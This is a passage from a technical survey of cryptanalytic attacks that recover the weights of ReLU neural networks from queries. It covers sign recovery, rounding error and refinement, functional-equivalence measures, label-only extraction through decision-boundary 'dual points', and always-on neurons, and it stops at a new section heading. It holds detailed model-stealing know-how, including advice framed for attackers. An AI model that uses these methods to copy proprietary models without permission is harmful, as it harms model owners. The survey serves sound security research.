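| 7 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

The paper describes this as high confidence, which fits the early layers better than the middle ones. In layers 5 to 7, both strategies relied on votes below the minimum of 0.75 that Foerster and colleagues recommended. All the signs were still correct, but this is only one network, and a wrong vote would have put a false zero into the equations for the rest of the layer. Running both strategies and keeping the more confident result for each layer would have raised the lowest confidence from 0.56 to 0.64.

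### What "polynomial time" means here

With s critical points per neuron, the wiggle takes 3sn queries for a layer of n neurons, and its computing time grows as s·n·d³, where d is the larger of the layer's width and the number of inputs. Solving the systems of equations also takes polynomial time. The combination by Liu and colleagues removes the last exponential step, the search over uncertain neurons, so they call their attack the first end-to-end extraction in polynomial time.

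These formulas give the number of steps in the procedure but don't guarantee that it succeeds. They take s as given, but no one has proved how many points a difficult neuron needs, and for some neurons no number may be enough. They also leave out the search for critical points, which can take arbitrarily long for a neuron that rarely switches. The combined method needs inputs where enough neurons are reliably off. It has found them in every network tested so far, but they aren't guaranteed to exist. The networks that Jagielski and colleagues constructed still require exponentially many queries, whatever method the attacker uses to determine the signs. Canales-Martínez and colleagues acknowledge that their attack can fail in unlucky cases and compare it to most attacks on ciphers, which are also heuristic.

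They also expect, but don't prove, that the number of bits an attacker needs grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic was enough to determine the neurons' signs in their CIFAR-10 network, although that experiment used signatures without the errors a real recovery would introduce.

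## Numerical precision and checking the result

The attacker calculates weights from differences between nearly equal outputs, so rounding limits their accuracy. Errors carry over into later layers because the recovered weights are used in the next layer's equations. To recover deeper layers, the attacker has to refine each layer along the way. The finished copy also needs careful checking, because it can have almost all the right weights and still be wrong on many inputs.

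### How differences lose digits

A 64-bit number holds about 16 significant digits. In the running example, f = 2·ReLU(3x₁ − x₂ + 1) − ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 4), the output at the critical point (2, 1) is 12, and 64-bit numbers near 12 are about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ apart. A second difference adds two outputs and subtracts a third twice, so rounding can shift it by up to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. This hardly matters for a step of 0.01 along x₁, where the second difference is −0.01. For a step of 10⁻⁹, the second difference is −10⁻⁹, and only five or six of its digits are correct.

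An inaccurate critical point also distorts the recovered ratio of weights. If the attacker places the first neuron's critical point at (0.0001, 1) instead of (0, 1), a step of 0.01 gives second differences of 0.0594 and 0.0194 instead of 0.06 and 0.02. The ratio of the two weights is then 3.06 instead of 3, and a shorter step would increase the error.

Longer steps reduce both errors, but another neuron may switch along the way. Abad and colleagues show that if rounding changes each output by at most η, it shifts a slope measured between two inputs a distance L apart by at most 2η/L. They get a rough estimate from short steps, then keep doubling the step as long as a short test at its far end agrees with that estimate. The test can miss a boundary, especially in low-precision arithmetic, and a step that crosses one may make the estimate worse. *Cryptanalytic Extraction on a Single Full Transformer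 Block with Arbitrary Precision* (2026) points out that in 16-bit arithmetic, rounding noise completely hides the change in output over very short steps.

### Why errors grow with depth

Carlini and colleagues estimate that an error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer becomes about 10⁻⁴ in the second. Even this second-layer error can make the third layer unrecoverable, because the hidden values the attacker calculates are too far from the real ones.

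One cause of this growth is that some of the equations are nearly redundant. Suppose a neuron's true weights are (1, 1), and two steps change its two inputs in the proportions (1, 1) and (1, 1.01). The correct measurements are 2 and 2.01. If the second comes out as 2.0101, an error of 0.005%, the solution is (0.99, 1.01), and both weights are off by 1%.

### Refining a recovered layer

To improve the weights, Carlini and colleagues use the positions of critical points instead of slopes. They do the following for each neuron in the newly recovered layer:

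1. Use the recovered weights to calculate inputs where the neuron should switch, at least as many as the previous layer has neurons. This requires no queries.
2. Search a short segment around each of these inputs for the place where the output actually bends.
3. Calculate the previous layer's outputs h at the corrected points, and solve w·h + b = 0 for all of them together.

For example, suppose the attacker has found the critical point (0, 1) of the first neuron, but measured its weights as (1, −0.33) and calculated a bias of 0.33. These values predict another critical point at (99, 301), and a search along x₁ finds it at (100, 301). Up to a common factor, only the weights (1, −1/3) and the bias 1/3 fit both points. Because the points are far apart, an error of 0.001 in one search would change the second weight by only about 0.000003.

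In the 2020 experiments, refinement reduced the relative error of a layer's weights from about 2⁻¹⁵ (3 × 10⁻⁵) to 2⁻³⁵ (3 × 10⁻¹¹) or better. The earlier layers must already be accurate, since h is computed from them, so the attacker has to refine the layers in order.

The search in the second step sometimes finds a different neuron's critical point. Shorter segments make this less likely but miss the right point more often. Carlini and colleagues choose a length at which roughly half the searches fail, and solve the equations with a method that tolerates outliers. If the new solution is no better, they keep the old weights.

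### The dispute over its cost

Foerster and colleagues found that refinement can take much longer than the rest of signature recovery. For networks trained on random data, it took 26% to 82% of the total signature time. For MNIST networks, the original program often failed, and after they repaired it, refinement took up to 33 times as long as the rest of signature recovery. In one layer of eight neurons, refinement took 34.7 seconds per neuron, which they later reduced to 23.3. Their published signature times for single layers exclude refinement.

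Foerster and colleagues recommend skipping refinement or running it in parallel with the attack on the next layer. Their unrefined signatures had errors of only 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁰, and the sign step still worked when they rounded the weights to 32 or even 16 bits. The next layer's signatures had errors of 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁸ when the earlier layers had 32-bit precision, compared with 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ at 64-bit precision. Skipping refinement therefore loses about one digit of precision in the next layer, which is acceptable in a shallow network. They acknowledge that the loss could build up and make deeper layers unrecoverable.

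Liu and colleagues found a faster way to refine. Their attack already collects thousands of critical points per layer to tell the layers apart, and it can reuse them in the third step without another search. They leave out the less accurate points in flat regions. Refinement then takes a small fraction of the attack's time, so there is little reason to skip it in a deep network. Rounding errors still limited their end-to-end attack.

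### Normalizing the columns

Refinement comes at the end of each layer, so the attacker has to merge partial signatures using unrefined numbers. Liu and colleagues found an avoidable source of error at this stage. Each recovered neuron has its own unknown scale factor, and in layer 2 of their 784-8⁽⁸⁾-1 network the nonzero factors ranged from 0.56 to 161.71. Each of these neurons supplies one column of the next layer's equations, so some columns contained much larger numbers than others. This difference in scale can greatly amplify small errors, although it wouldn't matter in exact arithmetic.

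The fix is to rescale each column so its entries lie between −1 and 1, solve the system, and then undo the scaling. Here are the results at one critical point in layer 3, where six of the neuron's eight weights were measurable. All weights are relative to the first.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Weight 5 | Weight 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 1 | 0.92 | −1.08 | 0.73 | −0.56 | 1.25 |
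| Without normalization | 1 | 0.95 | −1.13 | 0.76 | −0.54 | 1.24 |
| With normalization | 1 | 0.92 | −1.08 | 0.73 | −0.56 | 1.25 |

Across the layer, normalization made the partial signatures about ten times more precise. The share of critical points that the attack could merge rose from 88.9% to 96.2%.

### Comparing weights

The copy's neurons may be ordered and scaled differently from the original's, so researchers who know the original weights have to align the two networks before comparing them. Carlini and colleagues match each recovered neuron to the most similar original one, then multiply the recovered neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive factor and divide its outgoing weights by the same factor. The weight error is the largest difference that remains.

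Some copies produced outputs within 2⁻⁴⁵ of the original network's on all but a billionth of inputs, even though the copies' weights could not be aligned with the original's.

### Comparing outputs

The usual measure is (ε, δ)-functional equivalence. Two networks f and g are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set S of inputs if |f(x) − g(x)| is at most ε for at least a fraction 1 − δ of the inputs in S. Carlini and colleagues tested δ = 10⁻⁹ by comparing the outputs at a billion random inputs. If δ = 0, the outputs must differ by at most ε on every input in S. Finding the smallest such ε is NP-hard, even approximately, so in practice researchers calculate an upper bound. (ε, δ)-functional equivalence is still common in newer work, including *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) and *Algebraic Attack on Convolutional Neural Networks with Max Pooling* (2026).

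The table shows how the measures differ for three of the 2020 networks.

| Network | Largest weight error | ε for δ = 10⁻⁹ | Upper bound on ε for δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784-128-1 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 80-40-20-1 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹² | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |

For the deepest network, the upper bound is about 300 times the sampled error. There may be rare inputs with much larger errors, or the bound may be loose.

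An actual attacker doesn't have the original weights and can only compare outputs. Comparing them on a billion inputs would take over 300 times as many queries as the whole attack on the 784-128-1 network, but a smaller test is often enough. If the two networks' outputs agree within ε on 3,000 fresh random inputs, the attacker can be about 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than one input in 1,000.

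### Bounding the worst case

One way to get an upper bound is to follow the error through the network. Suppose a layer has weights A and bias b, the aligned copy has Ã and b̃, and the error in the layer's input h is at most e. The error in its output is then at most

‖Ã‖·e + ‖Ã − A‖·‖h‖ + ‖b̃ − b‖.

Double bars around a matrix mean its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. Around h, they mean the greatest length h can have on S. A ReLU never increases the error, so the calculation can start with e = 0 at the input and continue to the output.

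The formula printed in the 2020 paper has only ‖Ã − A‖·e + ‖b̃ − b‖. Starting from e = 0, it would give no error for wrong weights in the first layer, so anyone reproducing the calculation should use the full version. Even the full version can greatly overestimate the error, because it assumes the worst case in every layer at once.

Mixed-integer programming avoids this. It describes both networks with linear constraints and one yes-or-no variable per ReLU, and a solver then searches for the input where their outputs differ most. Solving time can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so this works only for small networks. The solver also had a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰. For Carlini and colleagues' networks, the propagated bound was often that small or smaller, and in those cases mixed-integer programming gave the worse bound, although it is exact in theory.

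### Neurons that never switch in the search region

The attacker can ignore neurons that are always off in the search region S, and the next layer's weights on their outputs. Always-on neurons act as affine maps there, so the attacker needs only their combined effect on the next layer.

Suppose the running example has two more hidden neurons, ReLU(x₁ + 30) and ReLU(x₂ + 20), with output weights of 1, and S contains all inputs with both coordinates between −10 and 10. Both neurons are on throughout S, and together they add x₁ + x₂ + 50 to the output. A single neuron, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 50), would add the same amount, so an attacker could not distinguish the two networks by querying inputs in S. With numerical outputs, the attacker can measure the sum directly. At (−2, 0), where the two original neurons are off, the output is 48 and the gradient is (1, 1), which gives x₁ + x₂ + 50.

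Liu and colleagues write that recovering the last layer naturally absorbs such a map, but this works only if the copy has a way to compute it. A last layer that receives only the outputs of the two switching neurons can't produce x₁ + x₂. To fix this, the attacker can put the combined neuron in a spare place in the hidden layer or add a direct linear connection from the previous layer.

The replacement is correct only inside S. At (−40, 0), the two separate neurons add 20 to the output, but the combined neuron adds 10.

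### Effective weights and coverage

Liu and colleagues count only effective weights, those whose two neurons are both active on some input in S. When they attacked each layer of the 784-8⁽⁸⁾-1 network separately, 104 of the weights they missed were not effective. Missing these did no harm, even though they outnumber the 64 weights between two adjacent hidden layers.

Even the share of effective weights recovered can mislead, because some weights matter on far more inputs than others. Suppose all 100 weights in an 8-8-4-1 network (64 + 32 + 4) are effective and the attacker recovers 99. The copy lacks a weight it needs whenever the two neurons connected by the missing weight are both active, which could be on 40% of inputs or on only one in 1,000.

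Coverage measures this directly, as the share of S on which no missing weight connects two active neurons. It is 60% in the first case and 99.9% in the second. Researchers estimate it by running random inputs through the original network. It doesn't depend on rounding or on a choice of ε, so it helps separate the effect of missing weights from that of imprecise ones.

Coverage can be slightly too high. A neuron may be off at some input only because of a negative weight that is missing from the copy. In the copy, that neuron would be on and could change the output, but the definition still counts the input as covered.

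In practice, a few unrecovered weights can greatly reduce coverage. The end-to-end attack recovered 76% of the effective weights in layer 7 of the 784-16⁽⁸⁾-1 network, but the layer's coverage was only 28%. When Liu and colleagues attacked the layers separately, doubling the number of critical points raised this network's coverage from 71% to 80%. Coverage rose only from 74.1% to 74.8% in the network of width 8, because the weights that no critical point can reveal were still missing.

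### What an error of 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ on 73% of inputs means

Liu and colleagues' end-to-end attack on the 3072-8⁽⁸⁾-10 network reached about 73% coverage of the search region. The relative error on that part was at most 3.6 × 10⁻⁴, so an output of 10 would be off by at most 0.0036. The 2020 errors are absolute, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Relative errors can also become very large where the original output is close to zero.

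On the other 27% of inputs, at least one missing weight is in use, and the reported figure doesn't limit the error. The copy may still be close at some of these inputs, since the error depends on how strongly the missing weight affects the output there. But the maximum error rises sharply when the test includes inputs outside the covered part.

A single weight in layer 4 caused most of the loss. It belongs to a neuron that is active on 98% of the search region, and the two neurons it connects are active together on 23% of the region. Liu and colleagues expect that more queries or a slightly smaller search region would improve the coverage substantially.

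The 73% also refers to the whole search region. Real images fill only a tiny part of it, so the missing weight might matter for nearly all of them or for hardly any. An attacker who wants to copy an image classifier should test the copy on images as well. The same caution applies to the agreement of over 98% that *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* reports on random Gaussian inputs.

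## Recovering weights when only the predicted class is visible

The attacks described so far calculate weights from changes in the output's slope. A service that returns only the predicted class hides these changes, because small changes to almost any input leave the label the same. The attacker can still find the decision boundary, the inputs where the prediction changes. This boundary is flat within each linear region and bends where it meets a critical hyperplane. The bends give the attacker most of the information that the slope changes did, but finding them takes far more queries.

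### Bends in the decision boundary

The running example, f = 2·ReLU(3x₁ − x₂ + 1) − ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 4), becomes a classifier if it returns "frog" when f is below 5, "car" when f is between 5 and 12, and "dog" when f is above 12. (Logits of 0, f − 5 and 2f − 17 give these classes.) The boundary between frog and car is where f = 5. This is the line 6x₁ − 2x₂ = 3 where only the first neuron is active, and the line 5x₁ − 4x₂ = −1 where both are active. The two lines meet at (1, 1.5), which is also on the second neuron's critical line. Carlini and colleagues call an input that lies on both a decision boundary and a critical hyperplane a dual point.

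The vector perpendicular to a flat piece of the boundary, its normal, has the same direction as the gradient of f. The normals on the two sides of (1, 1.5) therefore point along the gradients (6, −2) and (5, −4). An attacker who sees raw outputs can subtract the first gradient from the second to get (−1, −2), the second neuron's weight row times its output weight. An attacker who sees only labels can't do this subtraction, because they learn the gradients' directions, which can be written as (1, −1/3) and (1, −0.8), but not their lengths.

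The first neuron has no dual points in this example. On its critical line f is never above zero, so the boundaries at f = 5 and f = 12 don't touch the line. The attacker can't find where this neuron switches, but every input would keep its label even if the neuron had no ReLU and contributed 2(3x₁ − x₂ + 1) everywhere.

### Finding a dual point

The search has four steps:

1. Query random inputs until two of them get different labels, then bisect the line between them. The input (0, 0) gives frog and (1, 0) gives car, and the boundary between them is at (0.5, 0).
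2. Measure the normal there. Step off the boundary along one axis, then search along another axis for the way back. From (0.6, 0), the boundary is 0.3 away along x₂. A step of 0.1 along x₁ and one of 0.3 along x₂ cancel out, so the normal is (1, −1/3) up to a factor.
3. Move along the boundary in a straight line, here in the direction (1, 3), and keep checking that two points just on either side of the path get different labels. This works until (1, 1.5). At (1.2, 2.1) both points give frog, because the boundary has turned away.
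4. Bisect the path to locate the bend, find the boundary again beyond it, and measure the new normal.

(The 2025 paper gives the ratio of the normal's entries without its minus sign, which matters to anyone reproducing the second step.)

Most of the queries go toward measuring normals. With 784 pixels, each normal takes 783 searches, and each dual point needs two normals. The query counts in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* work out to about 265,000 per dual point. With access to raw outputs, Liu and colleagues needed about 6,300 queries per critical point for the first layer of a network with the same number of inputs.

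### From dual points to a signature

In a network with d₀ inputs, the two flat pieces of boundary at a dual point meet in a set of d₀ − 2 dimensions, called the dual space. The dual space lies within the neuron's critical hyperplane, which has one more dimension. A single dual point therefore doesn't determine the hyperplane, which could still rotate around the dual space. A second dual point of the same neuron usually determines it.

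The table gives the directions an attacker might measure at two dual points of an example first-layer neuron with weights (1, 2, 2).

| | Normal on the inactive side | Normal on the active side | Direction of the dual space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point A | (3, −1, 0) | (4, 1, 2) | (2, 6, −7) |
| Point B | (1, 0, −1) | (3, 4, 3) | (2, −3, 2) |

Here each dual space is a line perpendicular to both normals at its point. Only multiples of (1, 2, 2) are perpendicular to both lines, so this vector is the neuron's signature. Either point then gives the bias, as with raw outputs.

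The attacker also has to know that A and B belong to the same neuron. With three inputs, any two lines have a vector perpendicular to both, so the attacker must also check that this vector is perpendicular to the difference between A and B. With four or more inputs, the directions alone are usually enough, because the dual spaces of two different neurons almost always span the whole input space, leaving no nonzero vector perpendicular to both.

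For deeper layers, the attacker passes the dual points and dual spaces through the layers already recovered and applies the same test. As in the raw-output attacks, each point gives only a partial signature, and the same rank and merging problems arise.

### Finding signs by walking along the boundary

The neuron wiggle compares the sizes of output changes, which labels don't reveal, so Carlini and colleagues compare distances instead. From a dual point, they walk along the decision boundary in both directions and measure how far they get before a neuron in a later layer bends the boundary. On the active side, the target neuron adds to the changes in later layers, so a later neuron should switch sooner. They count each shorter walk as a vote that its side is the active one. They estimated that later neurons' values would change about 1.4 times as fast on the active side, and measured a ratio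 of about 1.2.

The attacker uses the weights already recovered to recognize bends caused by neurons in the current or an earlier layer. They then either discard the dual point or measure the boundary's new normal vector and continue the walk. No ReLU follows the last hidden layer, so walks there continue until they reach the boundary with another class.

### What the 2024 and 2025 attacks achieved

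Yi Chen and colleagues presented the first hard-label attack of this kind at ASIACRYPT 2024. According to Carlini and colleagues, it needs only a polynomial number of queries but takes exponential time because it guesses the signs. It handles only two-class networks with certain architectures, and the largest ones its designers attacked had four hidden neurons in two layers.

At EUROCRYPT 2025, Carlini and colleagues reported extracting a 3072-256⁽³⁾-64-10 network trained on CIFAR-10, with 832 hidden neurons and 935,370 parameters. Trying every combination of signs, as the 2024 attack did, would have taken 2²⁵⁶ steps. However, their experiment used more than the predicted labels.

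| Step | What the experiment used |
|---|---|
| Recovering the earlier layers | exact weights, supplied for each target layer |
| Measuring normals | gradients calculated from the network's weights |
| Grouping dual points by neuron | known neuron identities, with the grouping test checked separately |
| Computing signatures | the grouped points, in 64-bit arithmetic |
| Collecting points for the sign step | dual points and normals supplied in advance |
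| Detecting bends during a walk | the neurons' internal values |

The paper itself reports that the experiment was given layers and dual points, used calculated gradients and skipped the grouping. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* reports that it also used neuron identities, and *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* reports that it used internal values during the walks. None of the main stages, from finding dual points to walking, ran on labels alone. Still, the experiment shows that the shape of the decision boundary contains enough information to recover the weights. The signatures were usually accurate to 18 bits or more, and all 832 signs were correct. Signature recovery took 16 hours on a 256-core machine, not counting the grouping, and sign recovery took about 8.5 hours.

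A later version of the paper adds an attack that uses only labels, on a network with 32 inputs, three hidden layers of 32 neurons and ten outputs. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* points out that this network was artificial and not trained on any data. Its weight vectors were perpendicular to each other, and its biases were set so that each neuron was active about half the time. These choices make the sign step much easier. At dual points where all earlier neurons are active, walking on the inactive side doesn't change the later layers, so any bend the later layers cause must be on the active side.

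### Grouping dual points faster

Carlini and colleagues skipped the grouping because it required comparing about a million points in pairs, which they expected to take weeks. For a layer with d inputs, each comparison involves a matrix of about 2d vectors of length d, so the total time for n points grows as n²d³.

*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* tests whether two dual points belong to the same neuron using four vectors, the two normals at each point, instead of the large matrix. Once scaled correctly, the two normals at a dual point differ by a multiple of the neuron's weight vector, so the weight vector lies in the plane they span. At point A in the earlier table, (4, 1, 2) − (3, −1, 0) gives (1, 2, 2), and at point B, half of (3, 4, 3) − (1, 0, −1) gives the same vector. If two points belong to the same neuron, their planes share this direction, so the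 four normals are linearly dependent. Otherwise, the normals are almost always independent if at least four previous-layer neurons are active at both points. In deeper layers, the attacker first has to convert the normals to the layer's own input space.

The second method in that paper reduces each dual point to a single vector that is approximately parallel to the neuron's weight vector. The attacker can then compare two points by checking whether their vectors are nearly parallel. The approximation improves as the number of inputs to the layer grows. Grouping 2,000 points this way took about a minute, compared with about 847 hours for the original test.

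These methods also recovered some signatures from labels alone. On a 64-64⁽⁴⁾-10 network trained on MNIST, recovering the first layer's signatures took about three minutes. The second layer needed about 300,000 dual points and took 4.2 hours, compared with an estimated 1,479 hours for the original test. In the third layer, the attack recovered 26 of the 64 signatures in 6.6 hours. On Carlini and colleagues' larger architecture, the experimenters used gradients to find 100,000 dual points but did the rest without internal values. They recovered the first layer's signatures in 6.4 hours and 238 of the second layer's 256 in 4.2 hours. Extrapolating from 200 points, they estimate that the original test would have needed about 826,000 hours, or 94 years, for the first layer. This suggests that the estimate of "weeks" for a million points was optimistic.

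### Neurons that are almost always on

The 2025 attack needs at least two dual points for every neuron. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) object in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that the attacker may not find these points in deep networks with a polynomial number of queries.

They trained networks with 20 layers of 256 neurons on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (a similar dataset of clothing images), and measured how often each neuron was on for random Gaussian inputs. In each layer, they looked at the neurons that were closest to being always on or always off. The probability that these neurons were in their rarer state fell exponentially with depth. They then collected a million dual points and found that each neuron's share was proportional to 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the neuron is on. A neuron that is off on one input in a billion would therefore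 supply about one dual point for every 250 million from a neuron that is on half the time.

The attacker can ignore always-off neurons, but leaving out an always-on neuron distorts the signatures of the neurons it feeds into. Suppose a neuron in the next layer switches where h₁ + h₂ + h₃ = 3, and the attacker has missed the always-on neuron that outputs h₃. If h₃ tends to rise with h₁, the attacker will attribute part of its effect to h₁ and calculate too large a weight for h₁. Collecting more dual points can't correct this because the same correlation holds across them.

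Ito and colleagues left one always-on neuron out of layer 9 and then recovered the signatures in layer 10. The error fell at first as they used more dual points, then leveled off. It was smaller in wider networks, but an attacker can't choose the width, so one missing neuron can stop the attack from going deeper.

This evidence comes from random inputs, so it doesn't prove that a targeted search would also need exponentially many queries. The networks were also much deeper than any that researchers have extracted from labels. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found no always-on neurons in trained networks with eight hidden layers.

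### Recovering always-on neurons from the next layer

Ito and colleagues' remedy, cross-layer extraction, uses the next layer's critical points. An always-on neuron is a linear function of its inputs, so its weights appear in the equations for those points.

In the running example, suppose the attacker can only query inputs where the first hidden neuron is on, so it never switches. They have already recovered the second hidden neuron and can calculate its output h₂. They find three critical points of the second-layer neuron that adds the two hidden outputs and subtracts 3.

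| x₁ | x₂ | h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |

The only plane through these three points is 3x₁ − x₂ + h₂ = 2. The coefficients of x₁ and x₂ are the first hidden neuron's signature, (3, −1), although the attacker never saw that neuron switch. In the copy, this neuron has no ReLU. Its sign and bias don't matter, because the next layer can absorb them.

If a layer has several always-on neurons, the attacker can learn only one mixture of their weights from each neuron in the next layer. The attacker collects as many independent mixtures as there are always-on neurons and uses them as replacement neurons without ReLUs. The original weight vectors remain unknown, but the copy works without them. Ito and colleagues tested this on a layer with 1, 2 or 13 always-on neurons, depending on the network's width. In each case, they found the correct number of independent mixtures,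 and the space these spanned matched the true one to within an angle of about 10⁻⁸. Comparing dual points in pairs doesn't reliably work for this step, so the attacker has to test three or four together. Searching through all triples of n dual points takes time proportional to n³.

The polynomial-time claim therefore depends on what counts as success. If a network has n neurons that are each off on at most a fraction ε of inputs, and m that are each on for at most that fraction, a copy that treats the first group as always on and the second as always off is correct on at least 1 − (n + m)ε of inputs. The attacker may be able to make such a copy in polynomial time, but recovering every weight may take exponentially many queries, and the weights of neurons that never switch cannot be recovered. Ito and colleagues acknowledge that even the claim about making an approximate copy assumes dual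 points are measured without error.

### Finding signs from the normals

Two methods from September 2026 determine signs without walking along the boundary, using the normals that the attacker has already measured for the signatures. Only the normal on a neuron's active side contains a contribution from that neuron's weight vector, so it is usually the longer of the two. The attacker can't get these lengths from labels, but because the two normals differ only by a multiple of the weight vector, the longer one is also more closely aligned with that vector or its opposite.

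At the dual point (1, 1.5) of the running example, the second neuron's weights are (1, 2). The absolute cosine of the angle between this vector and the normal is 0.14 for (6, −2) and 0.21 for (5, −4). The second normal is more closely aligned, and it belongs to the active side. If the first neuron's output weight were 3 instead of 2, the normals would be (9, −3) and (8, −5), with absolute cosines of 0.14 and 0.09, and the attacker would choose the wrong side. The neuron wiggle also gave the wrong answer after this change. Because a single dual point is unreliable, the attacker has to combine many.

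The cosine method, from *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, averages the difference between the squared cosines over many points. A direct comparison fails in deeper layers and trained networks, so the method removes the distortion caused by the earlier layers and gives less weight to directions in which many other neurons' weight vectors point. With these corrections, about 45 points should be enough for a difference of three standard errors, according to a rough calculation.

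On a 784-128⁽⁵⁾-10 network trained on MNIST, the method got 506 of 510 signs right in layers 2 to 5, using 50 dual points per neuron. Walking along the boundary from the same points got 337 right. An exact check then corrected the method's other four signs. This check works because the normal on the inactive side is a combination of the other active neurons' weight vectors, while the normal on the active side generally isn't. Once enough neurons are known to be inactive, a single dual point can determine a sign. In the first layer, this works from the start if the network has more inputs than first-layer neurons.

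Tang and colleagues' method, Normal Alignment, takes a vote on a neuron's sign from each dual point. About 70% of the votes were correct in the deep layers of their CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 53% for walking. The wrong signs also had low confidence, so they could combine the votes with a system of equations, as Liu and colleagues did for raw outputs. The equations use only the direction of each normal because its length is unknown.

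| Network | Method | Dual points per neuron | Correct signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784-128⁽⁵⁾-10, layers 2–5 | walking | 50 | 337 of 510 |
| 784-128⁽⁵⁾-10, layers 2–5 | cosine | 50 | 506 of 510 |
| 192-64⁽⁸⁾-10 | walking and equations | 1,000 | 469 of 512 |
| 192-64⁽⁸⁾-10 | Normal Alignment and equations | 200 | 512 of 512 |
| 64-96⁽³⁾-32-10 | walking and equations | 1,000 | 296 of 320 |
| 64-96⁽³⁾-32-10 | Normal Alignment and equations | 200 | 320 of 320 |

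All these tests started from known earlier layers and known signatures for the target layer. Both new methods clearly outperform walking, but they ran on different networks, so the table doesn't show which of the two is better. An attacker would have to try 2⁵² combinations for the CIFAR-10 network and 2⁸² for the MNIST network to correct the signs that walking left wrong, because some of those signs had high confidence.

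Tang and colleagues also investigated why walking does badly in a network with the same architecture as Carlini and colleagues'. In the fourth hidden layer, the walks from each dual point met about 12 bends caused by neurons already recovered. Only 3% of the points gave a usable vote, and 53% of those votes were correct. Even in the first layer, just 54% of votes were correct, whereas Carlini and colleagues reported 100%. One likely reason is that Carlini and colleagues could change the target neuron there without affecting the others in its layer, while Tang and colleagues always walked along the neuron's own weight direction. The 54% figure therefore probably understates the accuracy of the original method.

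### Extracting trained networks from labels alone

The cosine method made a full label-only attack on trained networks possible. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* reports results for four networks with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 16 neurons and 10 outputs.

| Training data | Hidden layers | Dual points | Queries | Hidden neurons recovered | Label agreement |
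|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 20,000 | 5.3 billion | 64 of 64 | 98.477% |
| MNIST | 6 | 400,000 | 106 billion | 93 of 96 | 99.948% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 20,000 | 5.3 billion | 64 of 64 | 100.000% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 400,000 | 106 billion | 95 of 96 | 99.744% |

The four neurons that the attack did not recover in the six-layer networks were always off or active on at most 1% of Gaussian inputs. None of the four networks had always-on neurons. After normalization, the recovered weight vectors were within 10⁻⁵ of the true ones. Once the attacker has the dual points, computing the signatures takes less than three minutes for four hidden layers and about an hour for six.

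The attack uses almost all its queries to collect dual points. At 1,000 queries per second, 106 billion queries would take more than three years. Hiding the numerical outputs therefore makes the attack much slower, even for a network this small.

Besides accurate signs, the attack needed a way to reject false signatures. Some come from deeper neurons, as they do with raw outputs, but another kind arises when only labels are visible. Viewed from a middle layer, several dual points may lie on the same flat piece of the decision boundary. They then pass the grouping test, and the attacker mistakes the boundary's normal for a neuron's signature. To detect this, the attack translates each candidate signature back to the network's input and compares it with the normals measured there. It rejects any candidate that is nearly parallel to one of the normals at more than 99% of the group's points.

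The attack also recovers weights that Liu and colleagues could not. For some of these weights, it moves along the intersection of the neuron's boundary and the decision boundary until the relevant previous-layer neuron turns on. If no critical point can reveal the weight, it uses cross-layer extraction. It corrects signs by counting the measured normals that don't fit the neurons believed to be active and flipping the sign that reduces this count the most.

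### What agreement on Gaussian inputs shows

The agreement rates come from 100,000 inputs in which every pixel is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1. About half of the pixel values are negative, and the images look like noise. The copies reproduce the networks' decisions well on these inputs, but the results don't show how often they would do so on images of digits or clothes.

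The same distribution determines which neurons count as almost always off. A neuron that responds to a particular pen stroke may stay off for nearly all noise images but turn on for many real digits. Leaving it out would hardly affect agreement on noise, but could change the labels of real images. This problem affects only the six-layer networks, because the attack recovered every hidden neuron in the others. So the 1.5% disagreement for the four-layer MNIST network must come from errors in the recovered parameters.

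Agreement can also be high just because most test inputs get the same label. If a network assigns 95% of noise images to one class, a copy that always predicts that class will agree with it on 95% of those images. The accuracy of the recovered weights is stronger evidence that the attack worked. An attacker can't check the weights, so they should compare labels on real images and on inputs close to the decision boundary, where small errors are most likely to change the prediction.

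## Other activation functions and layer types

The attacks so far assume fully connected layers with a ReLU after each, but most deployed networks also contain other components. For each one, an assessor should first check whether the network is still piecewise linear. If it is, neurons still switch at sharp borders and the attacker only has to change the equations. Otherwise, the output also curves between the borders, and the attacker needs other methods.

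| Component | Piecewise linear? | What changes for the attacker | Published attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | yes | far fewer weights to recover | raw outputs and labels |
| Batch normalization at inference | yes | nothing, it merges with the weights | none needed |
| Skip connection | yes | a known term to subtract | raw outputs, in Transformer blocks |
| Average pooling | yes | one more known matrix | labels |
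| Max pooling | yes | many critical points disappear, ties appear | raw outputs and labels |
| PReLU, leaky ReLU | yes | a slope on the negative side | raw outputs and labels |
| GELU, SiLU, sigmoid | no | curvature replaces the sharp bend | raw outputs |
| Attention, RMSNorm | no | the regions between bends are curved | raw outputs |

### Convolutions and shared weights

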